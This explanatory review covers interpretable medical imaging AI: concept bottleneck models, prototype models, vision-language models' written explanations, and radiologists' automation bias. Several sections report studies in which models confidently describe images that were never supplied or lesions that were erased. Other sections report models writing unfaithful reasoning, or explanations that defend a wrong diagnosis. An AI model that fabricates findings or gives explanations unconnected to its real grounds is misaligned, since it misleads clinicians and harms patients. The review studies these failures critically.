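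A simpler test is to round every sign to yes or no and see whether accuracy falls. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) did this with models that sorted pictures of imaginary robots into two types using signs such as pointed feet. For some models, the signs had been chosen or labelled by software, which developers often use to save money. Correcting all the uncertain signs in one of these models reduced its accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Rounding the model's own predictions instead reduced accuracy by a similar amount, even though rounding doesn't change whether a sign is predicted to be present or absent. The researchers concluded that the models had relied on leakage, and they saw the same drop on two real datasets.

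Rounding during training removes the difference between 0.61 and 0.64, but some leakage could remain. If g wrongly outputs "yes" for a veil whenever there is ink on the skin, f still receives information about the ink. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead adds training to predict each internal value from the true sign, which discourages the values from varying for any other reason.

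### Right diagnoses from wrong signs

Even without leakage, a model can reach the right diagnosis from signs that aren't there. *ReCAP* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2026) studies models that check one sign at a time and stop when they have enough for a diagnosis, which gives the clinician a shorter list to review. Across five medical imaging datasets, 27.1% of the correct diagnoses from the best earlier method relied on at least one wrong sign. In one skin image, three earlier methods correctly diagnosed melanoma, but each used one or two signs that disagreed with the dataset's labels.

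Their own method, ReCAP, reduced the share to 9.6%. At each step it picks the sign that should best separate cases with different diagnoses. It can abstain when it is uncertain about a sign, and at the end it drops signs that made no difference to the diagnosis.

ReCAP also uses fewer than half as many signs, which probably explains part of the improvement. If each sign had a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a list of six would contain an error 26% of the time and a list of three 14%. A shorter list still helps a clinician who has to check every item.

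Correcting a model's mistakes about individual signs can turn a correct diagnosis into a wrong one. Suppose a melanoma has a veil and irregular dots, worth 3 points. The model misses the veil but reports an atypical pigment network that isn't there, so its total is still 3 and it correctly warns of melanoma. The dermatologist deletes the false network but doesn't notice the missing veil, so the total falls to 1 and the warning disappears.

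Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, examined attempts to fix this problem through training. They used three collections of breast ultrasound images with six groups of BI-RADS descriptors, and measured separately how much corrections harmed the predictions and how much they helped. Training a model for the worst possible correction reduced the harm, but it reduced the help by more in all 21 comparisons, so the corrected predictions were worse overall. The model was responding less to corrections in general. A model that never responded to corrections would show no harm by this measure, so a vendor's claim that corrections rarely do harm means little unless the vendor also reports how much they help.

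The corrections in that study came from labels agreed by two experienced readers or decided by a senior reader, not from a clinician working with the model. The same limitation applies to the knee X-rays and to *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), which simulated corrections in a model trained with sign labels for only 10% of its images. Correcting every wrong sign raised the AUC by 0.011 for masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. A clinician wouldn't know in advance which signs were wrong, so her corrections would probably raise the AUC less.

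### Did the model look in the right place?

A model can correctly label a mass "spiculated" while relying on part of the image unrelated to it. Tonmoy and colleagues found this often in their ultrasound model. For signs that describe the lesion itself, only 15% of the model's activation (its response across the image) fell within the lesion area, and the point of strongest activation fell there only 21% of the time.

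To fix this, they used outlines of the lesions to define two zones. The lesion itself was the zone for shape, margin and brightness, and a band just below it was the zone for shadowing and enhancement, where the tissue behind a mass looks darker or brighter. During training, the model was penalized whenever its response for a sign fell outside the correct zone. On new images, the share of activation inside the lesion area rose from 15% to 82%, and the point of strongest activation fell there 92% of the time. The diagnostic AUC also rose, from 0.869 to 0.892.

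The improvement in location is large, but the improvement in diagnosis may be due to chance. The collection has only 256 images. When the researchers repeated the training with slightly shrunken outlines, the AUC was 0.853, lower than for the model with no zones. It then fluctuated between 0.856 and 0.878 as they shrank the outlines further.

The zones also can't show that the model used the right property. Shape, margin and brightness share one zone, so a model could report "spiculated" because the mass is dark and still pass the test. Like an ordinary heat map, the map for "spiculated" can't show a radiologist which property of the mass the model used.

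Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried to show each sign more precisely. Their model uses an image generator to redraw the picture with a sign slightly stronger or weaker, then marks the pixels that changed. If strengthening "irregular streaks" changes the edge of a mole, the dermatologist can see which visual features the model links to that sign. The skin-cancer audit described earlier also altered images, but it did so to change the diagnosis rather than a single sign, and it relied on dermatologists to name the differences.

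In the example images, the marked areas are smaller and more specific than those from older methods. But Fang and colleagues give no score for how well these areas match experts' markings, even though their skin images came with them.

The model is also not very accurate at identifying the signs. The reported F1 scores combine the share of true signs that the model finds with the share of its findings that are correct. They averaged 63% for skin images and 39% for chest X-rays, about the same as for the best competing models. If the two shares were equal, an F1 score of 39% would mean that about six in ten findings were wrong, and a radiologist would spend much of her time deleting them.

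### Who supplies the signs?

Someone has to label every sign on every training image, so a seven-sign checklist requires seven times as many labels as a single diagnosis, and specialists will dispute some of the labels. Few suitable datasets exist. Skirzyński and colleagues counted the datasets used in 123 papers on concept bottleneck models published since 2020. Of these papers, 72 used the same collection of bird photographs, so much of what researchers know about these models comes from work on birds. Only 10 used the main collection for the seven-point checklist, which has 2,022 images.

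Wu and colleagues, whose CT model revealed the calcium shortcut, took their signs from existing radiology reports, so they needed no new labels. But the model was only moderately accurate at recognising findings, with an average AUC of 0.749 for 18 chest findings in held-out scans from one of its training sources. Its scores rose with the size of an area of consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the lung (a correlation of 0.58), but hardly at all with the size of a lung nodule (0.17).

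When Wu and colleagues restricted their classifiers to relevant observations, they changed the decisions for every patient at once. Correcting a single patient's result, as in the melanoma example, would be harder because the model represents each scan as a blend of thousands of overlapping phrases, without a separate value for each sign. A radiologist probably couldn't switch off one observation for one patient without affecting similar observations.

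Criteria can also leave out evidence that a model could use. Melanomas with almost no pigment may score few points for pigment network, streaks or dots. Even if the model could recognise them from another sign, the bottleneck prevents it from using anything that isn't on the checklist, and the dermatologist can correct only the signs that are listed.

Skirzyński and colleagues could measure this effect with their robots because they knew the exact rule that determined each robot's type. When the list contained all the relevant signs, correcting the uncertain ones raised accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%, better than the ordinary network's 88%. They then gave the model a list that covered only some kinds of feet. Even with every listed sign correct, the model classified 77% of the robots with unlisted feet correctly, compared with 92% of the others. Overall, the model remained about two points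 less accurate than the ordinary network.

They also simulated an expert who judged each sign correctly 80% of the time. With the complete list, correcting at most one influential sign per robot raised accuracy from 84.5% to 88.6%. Correcting all the uncertain signs raised it only to 86.0%, because the expert's mistakes cancelled some of the benefit. The exact figures won't carry over from robots to patients. But specialists also misjudge signs, so asking them to review the one or two that matter most to the diagnosis may work better than asking them to review the whole list.

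The benefit of corrections also depends on which signs the reviewer gets wrong. A language model that was about as accurate on average as the simulated expert recovered only 11% of the possible improvement, while the expert recovered 42%. Most of the language model's mistakes were about whether the robot had knees, the sign that most often needed correcting. In breast imaging, the equivalent would be a margin that is hard for both the program and the radiologist to judge.

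Most concept bottleneck models treat the signs as separate features, although diseases tend to produce them in combination. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) warns that ignoring these links may lead a model to learn false associations. It instead builds the relationships between diseases and signs into the model with guidance from radiologists.

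### A model that explains itself with BI-RADS

Harmanani and colleagues' main system, MedCBR, looks closest to what a radiologist would want, because it writes an explanation that refers to BI-RADS. For each training image, a vision-language model receives the signs, the diagnosis and a BI-RADS guideline, and writes a report. An image model then learns from the images and reports to predict the signs and the diagnosis. For a new patient, the image model makes these predictions, and a language model uses them with the guideline to explain what each sign implies, which BI-RADS category fits and what to do next.

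MedCBR had an AUC of 0.942 on ultrasound and 0.840 on mammography, better than every other model in the comparison. It achieved this partly by dropping the bottleneck, which would have required it to compute the diagnosis from the signs. It instead predicts the signs and the diagnosis separately from the image features, so if a radiologist deletes "spiculated", the probability of cancer stays the same. When the researchers had the model compute the diagnosis from the signs but kept the guideline-based reports in training, the AUC was 0.920 on ultrasound and 0.831 on mammography. Letting radiologists correct the diagnosis through the signs would therefore have lowered the AUC by 0.022 and 0.009.

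Another problem is that the instructions tell the language model to assume the diagnosis is correct, so its task is to defend the diagnosis even when it is wrong. In one example, the system called a benign mass malignant. According to the explanation, a regular shape strongly favours a benign finding, but the obscured margin and moderate density justified category 4 anyway. A radiologist might notice that this argument is weak, but a more fluent one would be harder to reject.

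One radiologist rated MedCBR's explanations for 20 cases without knowing the biopsy results. MedCBR interpreted about 95% of the signs correctly. Its scores for the BI-RADS category were 86% on ultrasound and 80% on mammography. A wrong category still received most of the credit if it correctly indicated benign or malignant.

A general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-VL, scored even higher, with 100% for interpreting signs and 98% and 90% for the category, yet it detected only 30% of the cancers on ultrasound and 42% on mammography. Harmanani and colleagues suggest that such models may pick signs that make the explanation simple, whether or not the image supports them. The rating therefore measures how well an explanation follows BI-RADS, not whether it describes the patient.

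### Justifying a diagnosis by resemblance

Prototype models instead compare the new image with stored examples and base the decision on which ones it resembles. *A case-based interpretable deep learning model for classification of mass lesions in digital mammography* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) describes one for breast masses. The model stores small patches from training mammograms, each typical of one kind of margin. It compares parts of a new mass with every stored patch, uses the similarity scores to classify the mass's margin, and predicts malignancy from that. The radiologist sees the matching part of the new image, the stored patch and the similarity score.

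Radiologists marked the relevant areas on some of the training images, and training penalised the model for finding matches outside those areas. Barnett and colleagues found that the model classified margins at least as accurately as an ordinary network trained on the same data.

Showing a similar case is appealing because doctors also learn from earlier patients, but a resemblance is harder to check than a named sign. Suppose the model gives the edge of the 14 mm mass a similarity of 0.8 to a stored spiculated edge. The radiologist may agree that the two look alike, but she doesn't know which features the model matched. The score could come from the radiating lines, or from the brightness or the grain of images from the same machine.

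BI-RADS defines a spiculated margin, so a radiologist can compare a mass with the definition. No guideline defines whether a similarity score of 0.8 is high enough to count two margins as alike. If she disagrees with the score, she also has no obvious way to correct it. A clinician knows what it means to change a veil from "present" to "absent", but would be guessing if they lowered a similarity from 0.8 to 0.3.

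Barnett and colleagues' design reduces this difficulty because every stored patch belongs to a named type of margin. The radiologist can ignore the score and ask whether the margin is spiculated, as she would with a concept bottleneck model. A prototype model that classified a lesion as malignant directly from its resemblance to stored patches would give her only the pictures to compare, and an old surgical scar can look very much like a stored image of a cancer.

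## Can clinicians check a written explanation against the image?

A vision-language model can describe a mass in the words a radiologist would use and give a diagnosis in the same reply. Developers don't need specialists to label every sign on every training image, because the model learns the vocabulary from existing reports and other text. Unlike a concept bottleneck model, though, it can give a diagnosis that isn't based on the signs it names.

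### How the model writes its reasons

The software divides the image into small patches, and a network called an encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers. Another network converts these lists into the form that a language model uses for pieces of words. The language model receives the converted patches and the clinician's question as one sequence. It writes its reply one piece at a time, calculating how probable each possible next piece is, given the image, the question and the text so far, and adding a likely one.

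Suppose a radiologist asks a model whether a 14 mm mass looks malignant, and the model outputs, "Yes. The mass is irregular and has a spiculated margin." The model generated "Yes" before the sentence giving the reasons, so that sentence is a written post-hoc explanation and can't have produced the answer.

Developers can instead have the model write step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The reasons can then influence the answer, because the model calculates the answer partly from that text. But the model still has the image and the question, and either could determine the answer regardless of the written reasons. The model may also have written "spiculated" because "malignant" was already the likely conclusion.

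The image may have contributed little to the model's answer. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) argues that a model can do almost as well in ordinary training by ignoring the image as by using it. Suppose 100 training questions ask "Is there a mass?" and 90 of the images contain one, because people tend to ask about things that are there. A model that always answers yes is right 90 times. Using the image could correct only the other 10 answers, and adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't change that proportion.

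### What a radiologist can check herself

A model might write, "The mass is irregular, spiculated and dense, so category 4C." The radiologist can look for the radiating lines that "spiculated" describes and judge whether these signs justify 4C under BI-RADS. She still can't tell whether the signs led the model to answer 4C. It might have chosen the category for another reason and then described a typical cancer, which this mass happens to resemble.

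Comparing the diagnosis with the stated signs is quick and catches errors. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), a test of AI models against human experts, describes a case in which GPT-5 correctly noted a raised collarbone. The patient had dislocated the joint between the collarbone and the shoulder blade, but GPT-5 diagnosed a backward dislocation of the shoulder. *HERO* (2026) describes a chest X-ray model that reported no consolidation to suggest pneumonia in its reasoning but gave pneumonia as its answer. A radiologist can reject such an output without access to the model because the contradiction is in the text.

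Checking the signs against the image takes longer. Researchers reported in 2024 that GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepted images, gave flawed reasons for some of its correct answers. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) reviewed later models' explanations by hand and found the same problem. Some correct answers came with descriptions of features that weren't in the image. When a model misread the image at first, its later reasoning often reinforced the mistake.

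*Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026) automates this kind of grading. GPT-5-mini splits each explanation into steps, and GPT-5 then labels every step as correct or incorrect and as critical to the diagnosis or not. It sorts the errors into misread images, wrong medical knowledge and faulty reasoning. This is much faster than asking clinicians, but the grader is the same kind of model as the ones it grades and may make some of the same mistakes. An explanation could also be unfaithful even if every step is correct. To find out what determined an answer, researchers have to change something and see whether the answer changes.

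### Taking the image away

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images without supplying any images. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they confidently described visual details without mentioning that the image was missing more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions researchers commonly add when testing models, most did so 90 to 100% of the time.

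The team also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose images that were not provided, with 200 requests for each of five image types. "Normal" was among the most common diagnoses, but the model diagnosed disease more often overall, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If a skin photograph failed to upload, the model could therefore describe a mole and diagnose melanoma.

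Four models from the same period kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on six standard tests when Asadi and colleagues withheld the images. This figure overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. One of the tests has only yes/no questions, so a model that scores 70% with images would keep 71% of its accuracy by guessing. A test with five options per question is more informative because guessing would score only 20%. On that test, GPT-5.1 answered 65.5% of the questions correctly with the images and about 44% without them.

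Some of the accuracy that remains without images is legitimate, since a patient's history can point to the diagnosis. To exclude such cases, Gu and colleagues selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text alone. GPT-5 scored 66.3% on these with the images and 37.7% without, where guessing would again score 20%. The older GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without images because it often refused to answer, as a clinician would want.

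The researchers also took 40 questions and swapped each image for one that supported a different option. GPT-5 chose the correct option 83.3% of the time with the original images, but chose the new correct option only 51.7% of the time after the swap, so the image did affect many of its answers. The researchers acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to read.

Smaller models did worse. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, replaced images with close look-alikes. The models' accuracy fell by 48 to 61 percentage points in general tests, but never by more than 6.5 in medical tests. Part of the difference may be because the models were less accurate on medical questions to begin with, and because two similar scans can support the same answer. But one model, which its developers had trained further on medical images with questions,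 scored 58.8% with images and 54.8% without any, so it had learned to answer mostly from the questions.

Asadi and colleagues say that models do sometimes use images, but that neither a model's accuracy nor its written explanations can show when. They trained a small model that takes only text, not images, on questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, and the explanations it wrote were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

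### Erasing a lesion

A missing image is unusual, so a model might handle it badly but still use images properly when it has them. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, erased only the lesion and filled the gap with artificial tissue. The model then answered the same question as before, such as "Is there a polyp?" For comparison, Gurram also filled an area of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion alone. If a model answers "no" after both edits, it is probably reacting to the editing and not to the missing lesion.

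The preprint covers nine of the newest models: GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol from OpenAI, Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 4 Argon, 3.1 Pro Preview and 3.8 Flash from Google. They answered 83 to 89% of the questions correctly when the lesion was present, but still reported it in 41 to 62% of cases when it was gone.

Those last figures need a large correction, because two trainee physicians who didn't know which images Gurram had edited also reported a finding in 54.7% of their readings of erased images. Either the erasure left traces of disease or the physicians made mistakes, and in both cases it would be unfair to count every "yes" from a model as an error. The physicians' readings suggested that the erasure had worked only for colonoscopy images. The nine models still reported 45% of the erased polyps in those images, so they do seem to report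 findings that aren't there, at least for polyps. Any description of an erased polyp would have to be based on something other than the image.

Gurram trained a much smaller model, MedScope-4B, on edited images of this kind, and the model reported only 1% of the erased polyps. However, it missed all 48 collapsed lungs in an outside collection. According to Gurram, the first stage of training included too few examples of collapsed lungs, and a later stage worsened the problem by making the model too cautious. A version retrained with more examples found 53 of 100 collapsed lungs in new patients.

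This experiment tested the answers but not the reasons given for them. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a way to test both, though not specifically for medical images. The tester makes a small change to the image and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions the feature responsible. If erasing the radiating lines of the 14 mm mass changed the answer from malignant to benign, an original explanation that mentioned only density would have omitted a feature the answer depended on.

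### Rewriting the model's reasons

Researchers can also leave the image alone and change the reasons. Bhowal and Mahanta (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, did this with two small medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, on yes/no and similar questions about radiology images:

1. The model wrote its reasoning and then its answer.
2. GPT-4o-mini changed one clinical detail in the reasoning, for example "left" to "right", and worked out which answer the new text implied.
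3. The researchers gave the altered reasoning back to the model, either labelled as evidence or inserted as if the model had just written it, and recorded the new answer.

The table shows how often the model switched to the answer that the altered reasoning implied.

| Altered reasoning | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| labelled as evidence, all changes | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| inserted as the model's own text, all changes | 73.5% | 61.6% |
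| inserted, change to whether a finding is present | 86.0% | 74.3% |
| inserted, change of side | 17.2% | 47.4% |

When the researchers reworded the inserted text without changing any clinical facts, at most 3.3% of the answers changed. So the content of the reasons influenced the answers in both models.

It is weaker evidence than the totals suggest, though. The most common change was to whether a finding was present. If the question is "Is there a mass?" and the altered reasoning contains "there is no mass", the model hardly has to reason to answer. Changing which side a finding was on had much less effect, even though a report that names the wrong lung can do serious harm. There were only 29 of these cases for LLaVA-Med and 38 for MedGemma, so the exact figures are uncertain.

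The test also starts after the model has written its reasons, so it can't show where they came from. A model could write "spiculated" because the question mentioned a suspicious mass, rather than because of anything in the image, and then base its answer on that word. When Bhowal and Mahanta replaced the image with a grey rectangle, the models followed the altered evidence more often than they did with the original image (by 2.4 percentage points for LLaVA-Med and 12.4 for MedGemma). A convincing test of faithfulness would therefore have to change the image as well as the text.

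Hospitals couldn't easily run the stronger version of this test on a commercial product, because inserting text as the model's own requires control over how the model generates its reply. Bhowal and Mahanta had that control because both models they tested are openly available. One model wrote only about 11 words of reasoning per question and the other about 30, so the results may not apply to systems that write pages.

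### Text, heat maps or both

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) measured how explanations affect whether clinicians follow a model's advice. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each read 80 X-rays, 20 under each of four conditions: AI advice alone, advice with a heat map, advice with a written explanation, and advice with both. The advice named one finding, such as pneumonia, and was wrong 30% of the time. Three experienced radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained.

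Averaged over all the cases, the conditions didn't differ significantly. But when the AI's advice was wrong, participants with text alone were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with a heat map and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. Kayser and colleagues call following wrong AI advice *over-reliance*.

Wrong advice was most persuasive when the explanation was largely correct. In one example, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs of the lung, and the radiologists rated its explanations highly. In cases like this, participants who saw only a text explanation were about 10% more likely to agree with the AI than those who saw none. A clinician who finds the stated signs in the image may be reassured about a diagnosis that doesn't follow from them.

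Participants still liked the text best. They rated it above heat maps on all five qualities in the survey and judged the model with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the model with text, although both were equally accurate.

Text and heat maps together helped when right advice came with a good explanation or wrong advice came with a poor one. Accuracy in those cases was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation. But a clinician can't know in advance whether she has such a case. In the other cases, participants who saw text and heat maps did somewhat worse than those with no explanation, though that difference could be due to chance.

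The study has several limits. Participants worked online and judged only one finding per image, and specialists might have been harder to mislead. The model is also old. It predicted the finding first and then wrote an explanation, so the reasons it gave couldn't have influenced its predictions. A current model that reasons before answering might produce explanations that look worse when the answer is wrong, but the study didn't test this.

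### Step-by-step reasons and lists of diagnoses

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) reported a more favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. One group worked without AI. The other three each received GPT-4's advice in a different form: a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. Every radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image.

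Accuracy was highest in the group with step-by-step reasoning. It was 12.2 percentage points higher than without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), 7.2 points higher than with the short answer and 9.7 points higher than with the list.

| Format of the advice | Cases GPT-4 got right (of 20) | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| short answer | 15 | 25.0% to 30.6% |
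| list of five diagnoses | 13 (first on the list) | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| step-by-step reasoning | 16 | 30.4% |

(Where the table gives a range, the lower figure is for wrong diagnoses with a correct explanation, and the higher one is for cases in which both were wrong.)

Spitzer and colleagues think step-by-step reasoning helps because physicians can evaluate it critically. The table only partly supports this. Radiologists rejected wrong advice far more often with step-by-step reasoning than with a list, but about as often as with the short answer. GPT-4's advice was also right more often when it reasoned step by step. When the comparison included only cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. However, that comparison left out the cases where the format could matter most, and a separate analysis that adjusted for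 the correctness of the advice still favoured step-by-step reasoning. It therefore remains unclear whether the explanation by Spitzer and colleagues is right.

The result for lists is more striking. Doctors list several possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early, but Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete, so readers stop looking for a sixth. However, GPT-4's first choice was wrong in only seven cases, and in only four with step-by-step reasoning, so one or two unusually convincing mistakes could have produced much of the difference.

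The experiment also provides little evidence on whether clinicians can check reasons against an image. In the published example, the description given to the radiologists already listed a mass in the right eye socket and numerous masses in the liver. GPT-4's reasoning repeated these findings and concluded that a melanoma of the eye had spread. A radiologist could check all of that against the text without opening the scan.

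### Why clinical wording persuades

When a radiologist writes "spiculated margin", the phrase is evidence that they looked at the edge of the mass. A vision-language model learned the phrase from reports like these, so it can produce the same words without having used the edge. Clinicians who reasonably trust the phrase in a human report may therefore not have good reason to trust it in a model's explanation.

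A model that writes "irregular, spiculated, high density" every time it calls a mass malignant also lacks what Jin and colleagues called informative plausibility. Longer and more fluent text doesn't change this, and it takes more time to read. In the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, participants spent 36.0 seconds on an X-ray with no explanation and 42.8 seconds on one with a text explanation.

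Even so, the sentence makes a claim about the patient that the radiologist can check against the image. If she sees that the mass has a smooth edge, she knows the explanation is wrong and has good reason to distrust the diagnosis. A bare score or a heat map contains no such claim. The check is most useful when the text is short enough for her to check every sign.

However, a clinician can only check what the model wrote. Even if every sign it describes is correct, she would still have to notice for herself that the explanation leaves out a previous operation at the same spot.

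## How does AI advice override a clinician's own reading?

To notice what an AI output leaves out, a clinician needs a reading of her own to compare it with. Automation bias, which FDA's guidance warns about, can spoil that comparison by drawing her towards the AI's answer. In mammography, a radiologist commits an error of commission if she recalls a woman because the AI marked a harmless patch, and an error of omission if she misses a cancer because the AI left it unmarked. Either counts as automation bias only if she would have been right on her own, so a good experiment needs a reading without AI. (Clinicians also reject right advice, as happened in a trial on brain haemorrhage that the next section describes.)

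An abnormality the AI misses is harder to guard against than a false one it flags, because the screen shows nothing for the clinician to disagree with. *MDEF-AI* (2026), a concept paper, argues that clinicians treat the absence of an AI flag as reassurance, and do so more as their trust in the AI grows.

It is partly reasonable for a radiologist to be reassured when an AI system doesn't flag a scan. Suppose the system flags 90% of women with cancer and 12% of women without it, and 50 in every 10,000 screened women have cancer. Among the women it doesn't flag, only about 6 in 10,000 have cancer. But if the radiologist searches less thoroughly because that figure is low, she may miss those six cancers, which nobody else is looking for.

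### Searching less, anchoring and self-doubt

There are three main explanations for why a reader defers to an AI system. The table applies them to the invented patient's 14 mm mass, assuming the AI failed to mark it.

| Mechanism | What the radiologist does | What an experiment would find |
|---|---|---|
| less searching | stops early and never looks at the mass | her gaze doesn't reach the mass, and she finds it if she completes her search before seeing the AI's result |
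| anchoring | sees the mass, but starts from "nothing here" and adjusts too little | her gaze reaches the mass, and her rating is closer to the AI's if she sees the AI's result first |
| self-doubt | finds the mass suspicious, then decides that the AI must know better | she withdraws a finding that she has already recorded |

The best evidence that cues make people search less comes from an experiment that didn't use medical images. In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) asked 163 participants to find a rotated letter T among rotated Ls, on a noisy background that imitated breast tissue. When a T was present, a red circle marked it 75% of the time for one group and 25% of the time for another. When the circle was around the wrong letter, the first group found the T in only 42% of cases and the second in 62%. A third group, which saw no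 circles, found it in 63%. Wrong circles therefore lowered detection only when circles were usually right. The experiment didn't test how people search when a cueing system marks nothing, because in the two groups with circles, every display with a T had one.

Two recent studies of radiology residents suggest that self-doubt leads clinicians to follow AI advice over their own reading. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents received wrong estimates of a patient's cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they had chosen the right BI-RADS category, they changed the patient's management to follow the AI. A less thorough search of the image can't explain this, since they had read it correctly.

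In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI result and gave reasons for any changes. When they changed the category, they said about equally often that the AI had shown them something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than their first judgment. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. People don't always know why they changed their minds, but these answers suggest that AI advice changes readings in more than one way.

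### A purported AI system with 12 wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with the help of a purported AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
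|---|---|---|
| inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the second group of mammograms wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow suggested categories that were too high, an error of commission. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, the interface could also display a heat map with the result. This evidently wasn't enough to make the radiologists reject the wrong suggestions.

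The fall from 80% to 20% does not measure the harm done by AI, because every mammogram came with a suggestion. The 80% is the accuracy of radiologists who had been shown the right answer. Specialists often disagree about BI-RADS categories, and their accuracy without any suggestion was probably lower. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder than the others.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that the experiment measured responses to a simulated system, not a deployed one. A deployed system would probably be wrong in fewer than 12 of 40 cases. Radiologists would then see fewer wrong suggestions, but might trust each one more.

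### When a commercial tool missed the cancer

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), an abstract of work that *Radiology* published that July, describes a more recent study that compared reading with and without a real AI product. The 10 readers came from the UK's breast screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. They first read 60 mammograms without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later, they read the same 60 with Lunit's software, which marked every region that scored at least 10 out of 100. The software found the cancer in 26 cases and missed it in 14. It raised a false alarm in another 14 and correctly left the remaining 6 unmarked.

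For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% when they read alone to 39% when they read with AI.

The false alarms did not mislead the readers. Their median specificity in those cases rose from 21% to 39%, so they recalled fewer healthy women than before. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three AI marks, scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall this woman without AI, but only two did with it. Perhaps a score of 35 makes a mark easier to dismiss.

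False alarms did mislead radiologists in a smaller experiment on chest X-rays. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) analysed readings by five radiologists, who read the same 90 images four times, once without AI and three times with invented AI results.

| Invented AI result | Error measured | Without AI | With AI, three versions |
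|---|---|---|---|
| "Normal" for 4 patients with lung cancer | no follow-up scan recommended | 2.7% | 20.7% to 33.0% |
| "Abnormal" for 8 patients without it | unnecessary scan recommended | 51.4% | 80.5% to 86.0% |

In one version, a box outlined the suspicious region, yet the radiologists still recommended a scan for 80.5% of the false alarms. So being shown a location doesn't by itself explain why the mammography readers resisted. The mammography readers also had a score for each mark, while the chest radiologists saw only "Abnormal". The type of decision might also explain the difference, because the chest radiologists were choosing whether to order a CT scan for patients they believed were smokers aged 55 to 75.

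### How far to trust the 32-point fall

The readers in the study by Taib and colleagues may have recalled fewer women in the second round whatever the AI showed. That would have lowered their sensitivity on the missed cancers and raised their specificity on the false alarms, which is what happened. All ten read without AI first, so the study can't separate the effect of the AI from that of the second round, as it could have if half had started with AI. The 26 cancers that the AI marked provide another test, since a general reluctance to recall would have lowered sensitivity there too. The order may account for some of the 32-point fall in sensitivity, but the fall seems too large to come from the order alone.

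The mix of cases was also artificial, because the AI was wrong in 28 of the 60, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Readers who noticed may have trusted it less than clinicians trust a tool that rarely fails, and the experiment would then understate the problem. But with only 14 missed cancers and 10 readers, a few unusual cases could have shifted the medians considerably. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, lists other limitations the researchers acknowledged, including the single vendor and the readers' limited experience with AI.

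The eye tracking only weakly supports the idea that readers searched less with AI. For the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. Cases with no AI marks took a median of 25 seconds to read, and over that time the difference amounts to less than one fixation. This could explain the lost cancers only if the missing fixation would often have landed on the cancer. A better test would be whether readers looked at the cancers they failed to report.

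The breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane nevertheless writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that the eye tracking explained the mechanism. He says, as AuntMinnie had reported, that readers spent less time looking at the cases with cancer. The study's abstract instead reports shorter fixations for the false alarms, and these fell only from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds.

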